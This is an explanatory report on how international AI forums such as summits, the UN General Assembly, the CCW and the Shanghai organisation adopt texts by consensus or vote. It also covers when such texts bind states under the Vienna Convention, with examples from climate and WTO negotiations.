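# Consensus and Voting Rules in International AI Forums and Their Power to Create Binding Commitments

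## The forums, and the difference between adopting a text and being bound by it

Governments negotiate about artificial intelligence in several international forums, none of which has general authority over the subject. Each forum has a decision rule, the procedure for turning a draft into an agreed text. In some forums, the chair declares a text adopted by consensus, meaning that no participant formally objects, though some may disagree. In others, the members vote. At the AI summits, each government decides whether to sign a declaration.

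Consensus and voting rules determine who can block a text. A separate body of law governs which states are bound by it after adoption. A state takes on a treaty obligation only by its own act of consent, usually ratification, and most of the agreements governments have reached on AI so far are not treaties.

### Four kinds of forum

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers a G7 summit in France, the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai, all held within roughly six weeks in mid-2026. International AI forums fall into four kinds.

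The government hosting a summit chooses the guests and hopes to publish a joint text at the end, usually called a declaration. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit in the main AI series, and the United States runs a narrower initiative, Pax Silica, on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Governments sign or endorse these declarations without creating legal obligations, and a government that dislikes the wording can decline to join.

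The UN General Assembly gives each of the 193 UN members one vote. In 2025 it created two AI bodies: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, academics and civil society, and a 40-member scientific panel. Neither can issue rules. The panel's co-chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue's first session led to an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). Under its present mandate, the Dialogue will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

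States can also negotiate under a treaty that already exists. The main example for AI is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and decide by consensus.

A group of states can also found an organisation by a new treaty. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai is the clearest example. Anna Sytnik (Сытник), a Russian member of a BRICS expert council, writes in her column *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote in the organisation's council, which seeks consensus and decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach one. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has done something similar on a smaller scale with its AI convention, which provides for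 a standing conference of the parties.

The G7, the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, also adopt voluntary AI texts, and their membership is narrow. According to the World Economic Forum, quoted by AEI in *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, 118 countries are outside every significant AI governance initiative.

| Kind of forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force of the result |
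|---|---|---|---|
| Summits (the AI summit series, Pax Silica) | Governments that the host invites, often with companies in the room | Each government signs the declaration or does not | Political promise only |
| UN General Assembly and the bodies it creates | All 193 UN members, one vote each | Consensus, or a vote: a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommendation to states; binding on the UN's own budget and organisation |
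| Negotiations under an existing treaty (CCW) | The parties to that treaty | Consensus | A new protocol binds only the states that consent to it |
| Organisations founded by a new treaty (Shanghai) | States that choose to join | The rule in the founding agreement; in Shanghai consensus, then two-thirds | The agreement binds its parties once it is in force |

### One rule on its way to becoming law

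The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties are made, shows how long a treaty can take to gain legal force after its adoption. A conference adopted it on 22 May 1969 with 79 votes in favour, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It entered into force on 27 January 1980, so for more than ten years it had a final text but no parties. It entered into force for the Netherlands on 9 May 1985, according to the Dutch government's copy, Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969).

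Suppose that 150 states meet to draft a treaty with a single rule, which requires any company that trains an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power to let an outside body test the model before release.

The rule can fail in negotiation, before anyone votes on it. States that are home to large developers may stay away, or they may attend and bargain the compute threshold up until the rule left for the conference to adopt covers no existing model.

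Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Under Article 5, a treaty drafted inside an existing organisation follows that organisation's rules. "Present and voting" normally covers only states that vote yes or no. If 150 states attend a conference and 60 vote for a testing rule, 25 vote against and 65 abstain, only 85 votes count. The threshold is then 57, and the rule passes with the support of two-fifths of the states present. If the conference had chosen to work by consensus, a formal objection from any one of the 25 would have blocked it.

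The vote to adopt the treaty does not change any state's obligations, whether that state was among the 60 that voted yes or the 25 that voted no. Each state can still join the treaty or stay out of it, regardless of how it voted.

Under Article 12, a signature by itself binds a state only if the treaty so provides or the states otherwise intended it. For most large multilateral treaties, a government that signs is signaling support and an intention to seek approval at home. In the meantime, Article 18 obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory of the testing treaty would probably breach this duty if it passed a law forbidding developers to admit outside testers, but probably not if it merely allowed untested models to go on sale. A government can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party.

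Consent to be bound is the decisive act, and Articles 11 to 17 cover its forms. The usual ones are ratification, acceptance and approval, along with accession for a state joining a treaty that others have already negotiated. These forms have the same legal effect, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The choice between them mostly reflects domestic procedure. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent counts only once the state has exchanged its instrument with the other states, deposited it with the treaty's depositary (the official keeper) or, if the states so agreed, notified them of it. In November 2026, for example, Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the Shanghai agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, as Вести.ru reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества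 по ИИ*.

The testing rule could wait years for ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", lists a parliamentary decision, consultation between ministries, a legal review and new domestic rules as possible requirements for ratification. Article 19 also lets a state ratify with reservations, statements that exclude or modify a provision for that state, unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government might accept the testing rule except for models it trains for its armed forces. But under Article 17, it could not consent to only half of the treaty unless the treaty allowed this or the other contracting states agreed.

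Even then the treaty may bind no one, because it may not have entered into force. Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Under that default, any one of the 150 states could block the testing treaty by doing nothing. Drafters therefore set a lower number, but even that can be hard to reach. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states. By autumn 2026 it had 21 signatures and one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

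If the testing treaty requires 40 ratifications and receives them, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties binds those 40 states to perform it in good faith. The duty falls on the states, so a company must submit to testing only once national law requires it, which in many countries takes a new statute. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. The other parties therefore have grounds for complaint against a state whose parliament never passes the statute, but that state's companies can keep releasing untested models in the meantime.

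Even if all 40 parties comply, the treaty does not bind other states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. These rules matter a great deal for AI because so few states host most of the computing power. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN scientific panel's first report puts the United States' share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at roughly 15%. If neither ratifies, the testing treaty could have 40 parties or 140 and still leave about nine-tenths of that capacity in states with no obligations under it. The parties could make testing a condition of sale in their own markets, which might well persuade a company to test, but this would not put the United States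 or China under any duty.

### Why a General Assembly resolution recommends

If the General Assembly adopted the same testing rule as a resolution, even with all 193 members in favour, no state would have to apply it. Articles 10, 11, 13 and 14 of the UN Charter, all in the United Nations' *Chapter IV*, allow the Assembly only to make recommendations to states on such matters. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting on important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority on the rest. A larger majority gives a resolution more political weight but does not change its legal character, because it does not expand the Assembly's powers.

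The Assembly's decisions do bind inside the UN. Under Article 17, members must bear the organisation's expenses as the Assembly divides them, and under Article 19, a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote. Article 22 lets the Assembly establish the subsidiary organs it considers necessary. It could therefore found an AI testing agency and spread the cost over every member, but it would still have no power to make any state or company hand over a model. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) names lack of enforceability, funding, and the rivalry between the United States and China as the three main challenges for the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, both of which the Assembly created.

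The Security Council is the UN organ that can bind states without asking each of them. States that join the UN agree under Article 25 of its Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Those decisions need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision that is not procedural. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto a testing rule it did not want for its own developers.

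### What soft law can still do

Lawyers use the term soft law for texts like these, in which states set out a standard of conduct without taking on a legal obligation. A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is soft law. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a declaration could be a treaty if its signatories meant it as one. Signature is also a poor guide. In late June 2026, 35 states signed a joint statement on AI at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, and because it was a political statement, it needed no further step to be complete. On 16 July, 29 states signed the Shanghai agreement, but they still had to ratify it or complete an equivalent procedure. China was the first to ratify, as La Verità reported in *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza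 artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

Soft law can lead to hard law. In resolution 2166 of December 1966, the General Assembly called the conference that produced the Vienna Convention and asked it to embody its results in an international convention (United Nations, 2008). A resolution containing the testing rule could start a treaty process in the same way, and could also give parliaments wording to enact the rule at home without a treaty. Over time, a standard may also become customary law if states generally follow it and regard it as legally required. Article 38 leaves this route open for treaty rules, which can then bind states that never joined the treaty. For an AI rule this route looks slow, and the practice would have to include the states where developers train large models.

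Soft law is weak because a government can drop it without breaching a legal obligation. In May 2026 the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme. The leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process.

Governments can still attach money and pressure to non-binding texts. The Pax Silica declaration creates no legal duties, yet after the June summit the US State Department invited applications for a related programme, with three agreements of between $1 million and $50 million each. Sytnik writes that Washington had also drafted but not issued a warning that partners which join the rival Chinese system may lose their place in the coalition. Kazakhstan has joined both without breaking any rule, and she expects it to be the first state to find out in practice whether a government can belong to both.

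## How consensus decisions are made and who gains from them

Most forums that discuss AI try to reach consensus first. By the time the chair asks for objections, delegations have usually spent weeks on the wording, and much of the bargaining has taken place in meetings closed to some of them.

### From the draft to the gavel

In UN bodies, the chair often writes the first draft, or a group of states sponsors its own. Delegations put square brackets around wording they dispute. For the testing rule in the previous section, a bracketed sentence might read "Parties [shall] [are encouraged to] require outside testing of models above the threshold". Whether the rule binds anyone would depend on which bracketed wording stays in the final text.

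The chair sends the hardest bracketed passages to smaller meetings. *Unanimity or standing aside* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023), which draws on fourteen years of observation at the UN climate talks, describes chairs who gather only the parties that disagree and press them towards a trade or a compromise. Some of these sessions exclude observers, and negotiators call them "informal informals". At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, ministers from rich and poor countries worked in pairs on the main disputes while regular plenary sessions kept everyone else informed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). Small meetings let delegations make concessions they would not make in public. Delegations left out of these meetings see the result late, when reopening it would annoy everyone who worked on it.

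Many UN negotiations then go through a silence procedure. The chair or facilitator circulates the text with a deadline and treats it as agreed if no delegation objects in time. A delegation that objects "breaks silence", usually on particular paragraphs. The UK did so in late 2025 on five paragraphs of a trade resolution in the General Assembly's economic committee, according to the UN transcript *Economic and Financial Committee* (2025). The sponsors, a large group of developing countries and China, kept the paragraphs and took the text to a vote. A silence procedure gives delegations little protection if the sponsors can still edit the draft afterwards. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, complained that the sponsors of this resolution had done so without consulting anyone.

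In the final meeting, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, only members present at that moment can prevent consensus, so a delegation that leaves early loses its veto. If a state is present but stays silent, other states may later argue that it accepted the text and can no longer contest it.

After a text is adopted without a vote, states may explain their positions. Some also disassociate themselves from particular paragraphs, putting on record that they do not accept them. The wording does not change, but the state can point to its statement if anyone later quotes the paragraph against it. States do this with voted texts as well. India voted for the trade resolution but disassociated itself from a paragraph welcoming trade deals among subsets of WTO members. At the same meeting, Argentina disassociated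 itself from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy, in all the resolutions before the committee, and promised to send the list later. If several governments do this, a text adopted without a vote can have much less agreement behind it than its adoption suggests. There are almost no legal limits on disassociating from a recommendation, whereas a government that wants a similar exemption from a treaty must make a reservation, which does have legal limits.

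### Consensus, unanimity and "general agreement"

Consensus requires less of states than unanimity, which means that every participant votes in favour or, under some rules, that none votes against. The UN's Legal Counsel said in 2002 that adoption by consensus does not mean every state favours every element of a text. The climate secretariat's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), as Rietig and colleagues quote it, lists only two international legal instruments that define consensus, the Law of the Sea Convention and the WTO's rules on settling disputes. Both define it as the absence of a formal objection.

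Because consensus does not require a yes vote, it helps governments that dislike a text but do not want a fight. A minister would have to defend a yes vote at home, whereas silence commits them to much less. Rietig and colleagues use the term "standing aside" for when a delegation states its disagreement, or keeps quiet about it, and lets the others proceed.

The Legal Counsel treated "general agreement" as another name for consensus, but some negotiators use it for a looser standard, under which the chair may disregard one or two objections if a text has very broad support. Rietig and colleagues want chairs to ask an objector openly whether it will stand aside, and they want objectors to refuse only if the text threatens the purpose or integrity of the talks. They accept, however, that a state can still prevent consensus by refusing.

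In practice, chairs often give way much earlier. At a climate meeting in Bonn in June 2019, a facilitator proposed moving a stalled discussion into a closed session. One negotiator objected without offering any argument on the substance, and the facilitator dropped the idea, so a single objection worked as a veto even over the meeting format.

### Overruling a lone objector

The chair decides whether an intervention from the floor amounts to a formal objection, and the best-known dispute over that power came at the end of the Cancún conference. Bolivia opposed the main package, the Cancún Agreements, because it thought them too weak. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that there is no consensus when a country explicitly objects, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that follows such talks for developing countries. Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister and the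 conference president, replied that Bolivia had been heard and that consensus "does not mean that one country has the right of veto". She promised to record Bolivia's position and declared the package adopted, to a standing ovation.

By the Legal Counsel's definition, Bolivia was right that there was no consensus, because it had formally objected and had not agreed to stand aside. Vihma (2011) judged in *A climate of consensus* that the conference had stretched the concept further than ever before in the climate talks. Espinosa could do this because the parties had never adopted their rules of procedure. They applied a draft without its voting rule, so no agreed text defined consensus or provided for a vote instead. The United States supported her on this ground, observing that practice in the talks had been closer to general agreement than to consensus.

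Espinosa also had broad support among the delegates. The Copenhagen conference had failed a year earlier, when delegates had only "taken note" of an accord negotiated by a group of leaders, and many feared that a second failure would end the process. Rietig and colleagues credit her with months of open consultation beforehand, which made it hard to claim that she had ignored anyone. Her ruling also placed few legal obligations on Bolivia, since most parties did not regard the conference's decisions as legally binding.

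Other chairs have done the same. The Financial Express's *No consensus on what consensus is* recounts that in 1992 a French chair gavelled through the climate convention over Saudi and Kuwaiti objections. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari conference president ignored Russia's request to speak and adopted an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. In Paris in 2015, the French conference president let Nicaragua speak only after he had adopted the Paris Agreement. The 2025 conference in Belém also ended in confusion and dispute, which Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025) traces to the same uncertainty about when a disagreeing party must step aside.

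These rulings saved the texts, but Russia and Saudi Arabia retaliated by obstructing the process. Russia blocked the start of work at the next negotiating session, in June 2013, and Saudi Arabia has opposed the draft voting rule since 1992. A chair can therefore overrule an objector once, at the end of a conference, if nearly everyone else wants the text, but a forum that must reconvene every year cannot rely on doing so.

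### Five states and one obligation

A simple model shows how a single objector can limit a text. Suppose five states are negotiating how strict the testing rule should be, on a scale where 0 means no obligation. Their preferred strengths are 10, 40, 60, 70 and 90. No rule exists yet, so if the talks fail, they stay at 0. Each state judges a text by its distance from the strength it prefers, so it accepts anything up to twice that strength. The state that prefers 10 finds a rule of 20 as unattractive as no rule, so it would refuse anything stricter than 20.

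The five limits are therefore 20, 80, 120, 140 and 180. Consensus needs all five states, so it can reach 20 at most, although four of them would accept 80. Under majority voting with open amendments, the states settle at 60, the median of the levels they prefer. A proposal to raise it to 70 wins only two votes, from the states that want 70 and 90, and a proposal to cut it to 40 also wins two.

| Procedure | Result | State that sets the result |
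|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all five | 20 at most | The one that wants 10 |
| The chair overrules the state that wants 10 | 80 at most | The one that wants 40 |
| Majority vote, open amendments | 60 | The one that wants 60 |
| Majority vote on one take-it-or-leave-it text, written by the state that wants 90 | 90 | The one that wants 90 |

Under consensus, the preferences of the other four states hardly matter. If each of them wanted a rule 20 points stricter, the strictest rule that could pass would still be 20. If the least willing state's preference moved from 10 to 15, that limit would rise to 30. Campaigners who want a stronger consensus text therefore gain most by lobbying the most reluctant government, even if the four friendlier ones are easier to meet.

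The chair also has influence below the ceiling, because the text considered last is adopted if everyone believes it is the last. Suppose two texts are on the table, at 12 and 18. The reluctant state prefers 12 and the other four prefer 18, but all five prefer either text to no rule. If the chair takes 12 first, the four can refuse it, knowing that the reluctant state will then accept 18. If the chair takes 18 first, the reluctant state refuses it and gets 12.

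Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, stated the general point in a 1980 book on North Atlantic fisheries as the law of the least ambitious program. Where states can regulate only by agreement among all the significant parties, and consider a measure only on its own merits, they can do no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) examined how often these conditions hold. In a database of environmental agreements, the formal rule was consensus or unanimity in 47% of cases, but states used one or the other in 79%. Qualified majority voting was the formal rule in 22% of cases but was used in only 8%, so states that had the right to outvote one another mostly did not use it.

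A reluctant state may accept a stricter text than it would on the text's merits alone if it gets something else in return. In the 1980s the UK was the least willing member in European Community talks on emissions from large power plants, and every member had a veto. The other governments compensated the UK's allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions.

Hovi and Sprinz also point out that the law assumes no common rule is already in place. If the five states already had a binding rule of 60, consensus would protect it, because the state that wants 10 could not weaken it without the agreement of the other four. After the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any one permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing their removal. Governments negotiating on AI have few binding rules to protect so far, so the status quo is close to 0 and consensus favours the state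 that wants least.

In the model, an ambitious state prefers a weak text to none, but Bolivia tried to stop a text it found too weak. A state may do that if it believes a poor agreement will relieve the pressure for a better one, so consensus can fail because a text is too weak as well as because it is too strong.

A majority result of 60 also fixes only the wording of a treaty, and the state that wants 10 would not ratify it. A crude way to compare treaties is to multiply the strength of the rule by the share of compute it covers. If the reluctant state is home to three-quarters of the relevant compute, which is about the US share in the UN panel's figures, the majority's treaty scores 60 times a quarter, or 15. A consensus treaty with a strength just under 20 that all five states ratify scores almost 20. The majority's treaty scores higher only if the reluctant state holds less than about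 two-thirds of the compute.

### What the threat of a vote does

States can also negotiate for consensus with a vote in reserve. At the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982), delegations had what they called a gentleman's agreement to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance and not to vote until those efforts were exhausted. The rules allowed a cooling-off period before any vote, and adoption then needed a two-thirds majority. In practice, delegations spent years revising negotiating texts that the committee chairs had drafted, without voting on individual articles.

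In the five-state model, the reserve vote changes what happens if talks fail. The state that wants 10 must now compare a text with the 60 that a majority could adopt, rather than with 0, so it may accept 35, which it would have refused before. This works only if a treaty of 60 would affect that state even if it didn't join. A shipping treaty would, because coastal states could apply new limits to foreign ships whether or not the ships' home governments had joined. A testing rule would have a similar effect if the parties made testing a condition of sale in large markets.

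Developing countries also had a reason to be patient. They had enough votes to win at the conference, but a sea treaty without the main naval and mining powers would have been worth much less to them. The conference eventually voted in April 1982, and the United States voted against the treaty.

The climate talks have no such fallback. Their draft rule 42 would have allowed a vote as a last resort, but disputes over it go well beyond Saudi Arabia's opposition. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* reports that donor countries, especially the United States and France, insisted on consensus for financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. At Cancún, Papua New Guinea asked for the option to vote "when all else fails", while Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia defended consensus. Less than two weeks later, Bolivia's own objection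 was overruled under the consensus rule, though it would also have lost a vote.

In the General Assembly, delegates can always fall back on a vote, so an objector can end consensus but cannot block the text alone. In late 2025, after a call for a vote, an Assembly committee adopted a resolution against illicit financial flows by 172 votes to one, with six abstentions. The EU regretted the call because it broke a habit of consensus.

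### Formal equality and bargaining power at the WTO

Consensus gives the United States and Bolivia the same veto. Richard Steinberg, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked why powerful governments would accept such a rule in a body that makes binding law. His article *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) covers the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

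The GATT's written rules gave each member one vote, but from 1959, when developing countries were joining in large numbers and might have formed a winning majority, members took nearly all their legislative decisions by consensus. US officials considered weighted voting, in which members have different numbers of votes, but rejected it, partly because they did not want to alienate developing countries during the Cold War. Steinberg argues that they did not need it because bargaining power outside the rules already weighted the decisions, which he calls invisible weighting.

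He traces negotiating rounds from start to finish. Members were close to equal when a round was launched. Any member could block the launch, so the mandate had to include nearly every topic that any member wanted, in language vague enough to offend nobody. Rich countries gained more influence once drafting started. Successful proposals usually began in Brussels or Washington and passed through widening circles of rich countries before reaching the "Green Room", a meeting of 20 to 35 delegations and senior officials. The full membership usually accepted the result with few or no changes. Weaker countries' proposals were on the agenda from the launch, but most were dropped in the working groups.

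Coercion came in the closing stage. In the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, developing countries used the consensus rule to argue that the new agreements on subsidies and dumping needed their approval and had to benefit every GATT member. They got the benefits without having to sign, and by 1990 only 13 of more than 75 developing members had accepted the subsidies agreement. Some US trade negotiators had wanted to threaten a separate arrangement among rich countries, but the State Department refused for Cold War reasons.

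By 1990 that restraint had gone. US negotiators devised what some of them called "the power play", and the European Community agreed to support it. The US and the EC put all the results of the Uruguay Round into one package, including agreements on services and intellectual property that most developing countries had opposed. They then joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, which together took about 40% of the world's merchandise imports in 1994. This didn't break the consensus rule, because each country still had its veto in the old GATT, but the veto meant little once the US and the EC had left.

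Steinberg argues that powerful states kept consensus because it served them. It made the results look legitimate, especially to the public at home. It also gave the drafters of the final package information they needed, because a state that can block a text has to reveal what it cannot accept. He calls the arrangement organised hypocrisy. Part of his evidence comes from interviews with US and European negotiators, who had reason to present their strategy as deliberate, though the withdrawal from the GATT is documented. He also expected the method to weaken as trade power spread to more countries, so the Uruguay Round was probably its high point.

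On AI, the United States has an outside option in Pax Silica and China has one in the Shanghai organisation, so each can offer partners chips, models or investment without a UN consensus. If a government blocks a text in a universal forum, the subject may move to one of these groups.

### What consensus offers, and what a small state can do with it

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations. A government that can stop a text has less reason to walk out, and its lawyers will have read every line before adoption. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, associates unanimity with high compliance and easier recruitment of members, but also with slow decisions. Rietig and colleagues similarly claim that states find consensus decisions easier to implement and comply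 with them more faithfully.

Undemanding rules may explain part of that compliance. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, also in Simmons and Steinberg's volume, that states often comply well because they write treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway. In the five-state model, a rule of 15 would have an excellent compliance record, since four of the states wanted to do far more and the fifth nearly as much. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that consensus produces better rules, unless those rules also required some state to change its behaviour. In a survey that Forethought also summarises, staff at international organisations saw consensus rules as making an organisation worse at solving problems.

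The Center on International Cooperation sees the same trade-off in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, where including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept. The co-chairs could write their summary of the first session without getting every government to approve each sentence. The next co-chairs are to work towards common understandings, which will be harder.

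Consensus also gives a small state a formal right to stop a larger one, which it lacks in most of international politics. To use that right, it has to know what is happening. A paper in the series *Trade-Related Agenda, Development and Equity* lists opaque invitations to small meetings among the drawbacks of the WTO's informal methods, along with an atmosphere that delegates compared to an English club. *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), a hostile critique by the campaign group Focus on the Global South, quotes a delegate who said that developing countries had taken part in the talks and "we have simply been ignored". But Steinberg, who interviewed officials on the other side, gave much the same account of the drafting.

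A small state that blocks consensus must also be able to bear the blame. According to Third World Network, many developing countries at Cancún had concerns about parts of the package but went along because the choice looked like all or nothing. Only Bolivia refused, and Espinosa overruled it. Larger states have found it easier to object. Russia could respond to its treatment in Doha by stopping work the next year, and in the autonomous weapons talks a few military powers have prevented a treaty for years by objecting.

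A small state's veto is more credible when its opponents are unwilling to leave the organisation. In the Tokyo Round, developing countries acted together and had a legal argument that the larger states could not easily answer, but their opponents' unwillingness to leave mattered more. A decade later, the number of developing countries and the consensus rule were much the same, but the United States and the European Community were ready to leave, so the veto gave developing countries very little power.

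## How the UN General Assembly votes on AI

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its four main texts on civilian AI without a vote. States have since split over AI twice. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the members of the new scientific panel and lost by 117 to 2. In November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft about the panel and the Global Dialogue by only 79 votes to 57. Any one of the 57 could have blocked the draft in a consensus forum, but in the Assembly they could only record their opposition.

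### One vote each

Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, each member state has one vote, and most texts need only a simple majority. "Important questions" need a two-thirds majority. These include recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. The Assembly can add a category to that list by a simple majority.

Civilian AI is not on the list of important questions. The states that negotiated the panel and the Dialogue also kept both bodies away from peace and security. A July 2025 draft limits their work to the non-military domain (UN, 2025), and resolutions on autonomous weapons go through a different committee. An opponent of a civilian AI text could still ask the Assembly to treat it as an important question, but that would require a majority, and a state with a majority behind it could usually defeat the text.

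The General Assembly would need a two-thirds majority to use the UN's regular budget to pay for poorer countries' delegates to attend AI meetings, because that is a budget decision.

Abstentions do not count, so a text can pass on very few votes. The Assembly's rules of procedure require a majority of members, currently 97, to be present for any decision. If exactly 97 attended and 60 abstained, a text could pass by 19 votes to 18.

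Any member can demand a vote without giving a reason or having support from other delegations. It can also ask for a recorded vote, after which the UN publishes how each state voted. Each government must then publicly vote yes, vote no or abstain, unless its delegate stays away. Delegates sometimes press the wrong button or miss the vote. After one committee vote in November 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour, and the UN notes this below the tally in its list of results.

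### From committee to plenary

The Assembly does much of its drafting in six main committees. All 193 member states have a seat in each, so the same states vote in committee and later in plenary. The Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, takes most texts on technology and development. The UN's *Provisional Programme of Work of the Second Committee* (2026) set a mid-October deadline for submitting drafts on information technology, followed by about a month of informal consultations. It scheduled final drafts for mid-November and decisions for the week of 23 November.

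When the committee takes up a draft, it decides on amendments first, and any member can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. States can therefore dispute the wording and still let the whole text pass, as they did in November 2024 with the annual resolution on information technology for sustainable development.

The European Union tried to restore references to international law that had been dropped from that draft, but lost by 100 votes to 66. The United States tried to restore a passage based on the Global Digital Compact, a set of digital commitments that the Assembly had adopted two months earlier, and lost by 107 to 57. Hungary, speaking for the EU, and the United States then each demanded a vote on a paragraph they disliked, and the committee kept both paragraphs. After these four defeats, nobody asked for a vote on the whole resolution, and the committee approved it without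 one, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. A year later, the next version passed by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States against.

Governments put this effort into non-binding wording because later texts reuse it, and a phrase accepted in a minor resolution may reappear in a more important one. The United States defended its amendment as "agreed language", meaning words that other states had already accepted in the Compact and could not easily reject now.

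The plenary usually takes up the committee's texts in December, many at a time. At the end of 2024 it adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee, eight of them by recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. The plenary has the same members as the committee, so it mostly confirms the committee's result, though the totals move as delegations change their minds or miss the vote. The Assembly can also skip the committee stage, as it did for the resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue.

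### Four texts without a vote

| Date | Text | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity | China | Adopted without a vote |
| 22 September 2024 | Resolution 79/1, with the Global Digital Compact | Negotiated by all members | Adopted without a vote, after a vote on whether to consider a Russian amendment |
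| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica | Adopted without a vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Secretary-General's list | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft on support for the panel and the Dialogue | Russia | Approved in committee, 79 to 57 |

More than 120 members co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). They included China, as the British newspaper Morning Star noted when the Assembly adopted China's own resolution that July. The Chinese text urged the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI, and 140 states backed it, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную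 Россией*, 2026). The United States also supported it, so in 2024 the two leading AI powers supported each other's resolutions. It was easier for them to do so because neither resolution created an institution. Tajikistan has since sponsored smaller texts, including one of August 2026 that proclaims an international day of safe AI from 2027, as International Diplomat reported.

States found it harder to agree on the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a political text that the Assembly adopted at a summit in September 2024. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact about non-interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed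 by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the result.

Russia could also have demanded a vote on the Pact, but it had just seen that it would lose. Much of the Assembly's consensus forms this way, because delegations know roughly how many votes each side has, and a government that expects to lose badly often prefers to say nothing and explain its position afterwards.

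The Compact left open how the two new bodies would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on that question, which began with informal consultations in January 2025. They issued a first full draft in March, and delegations had gone through it five times by mid-May, according to the timetable on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. On 26 August, the Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325. The UN's library record lists it as "Adopted without vote".

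Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it was retreating from its priorities, above all help with building capacity.

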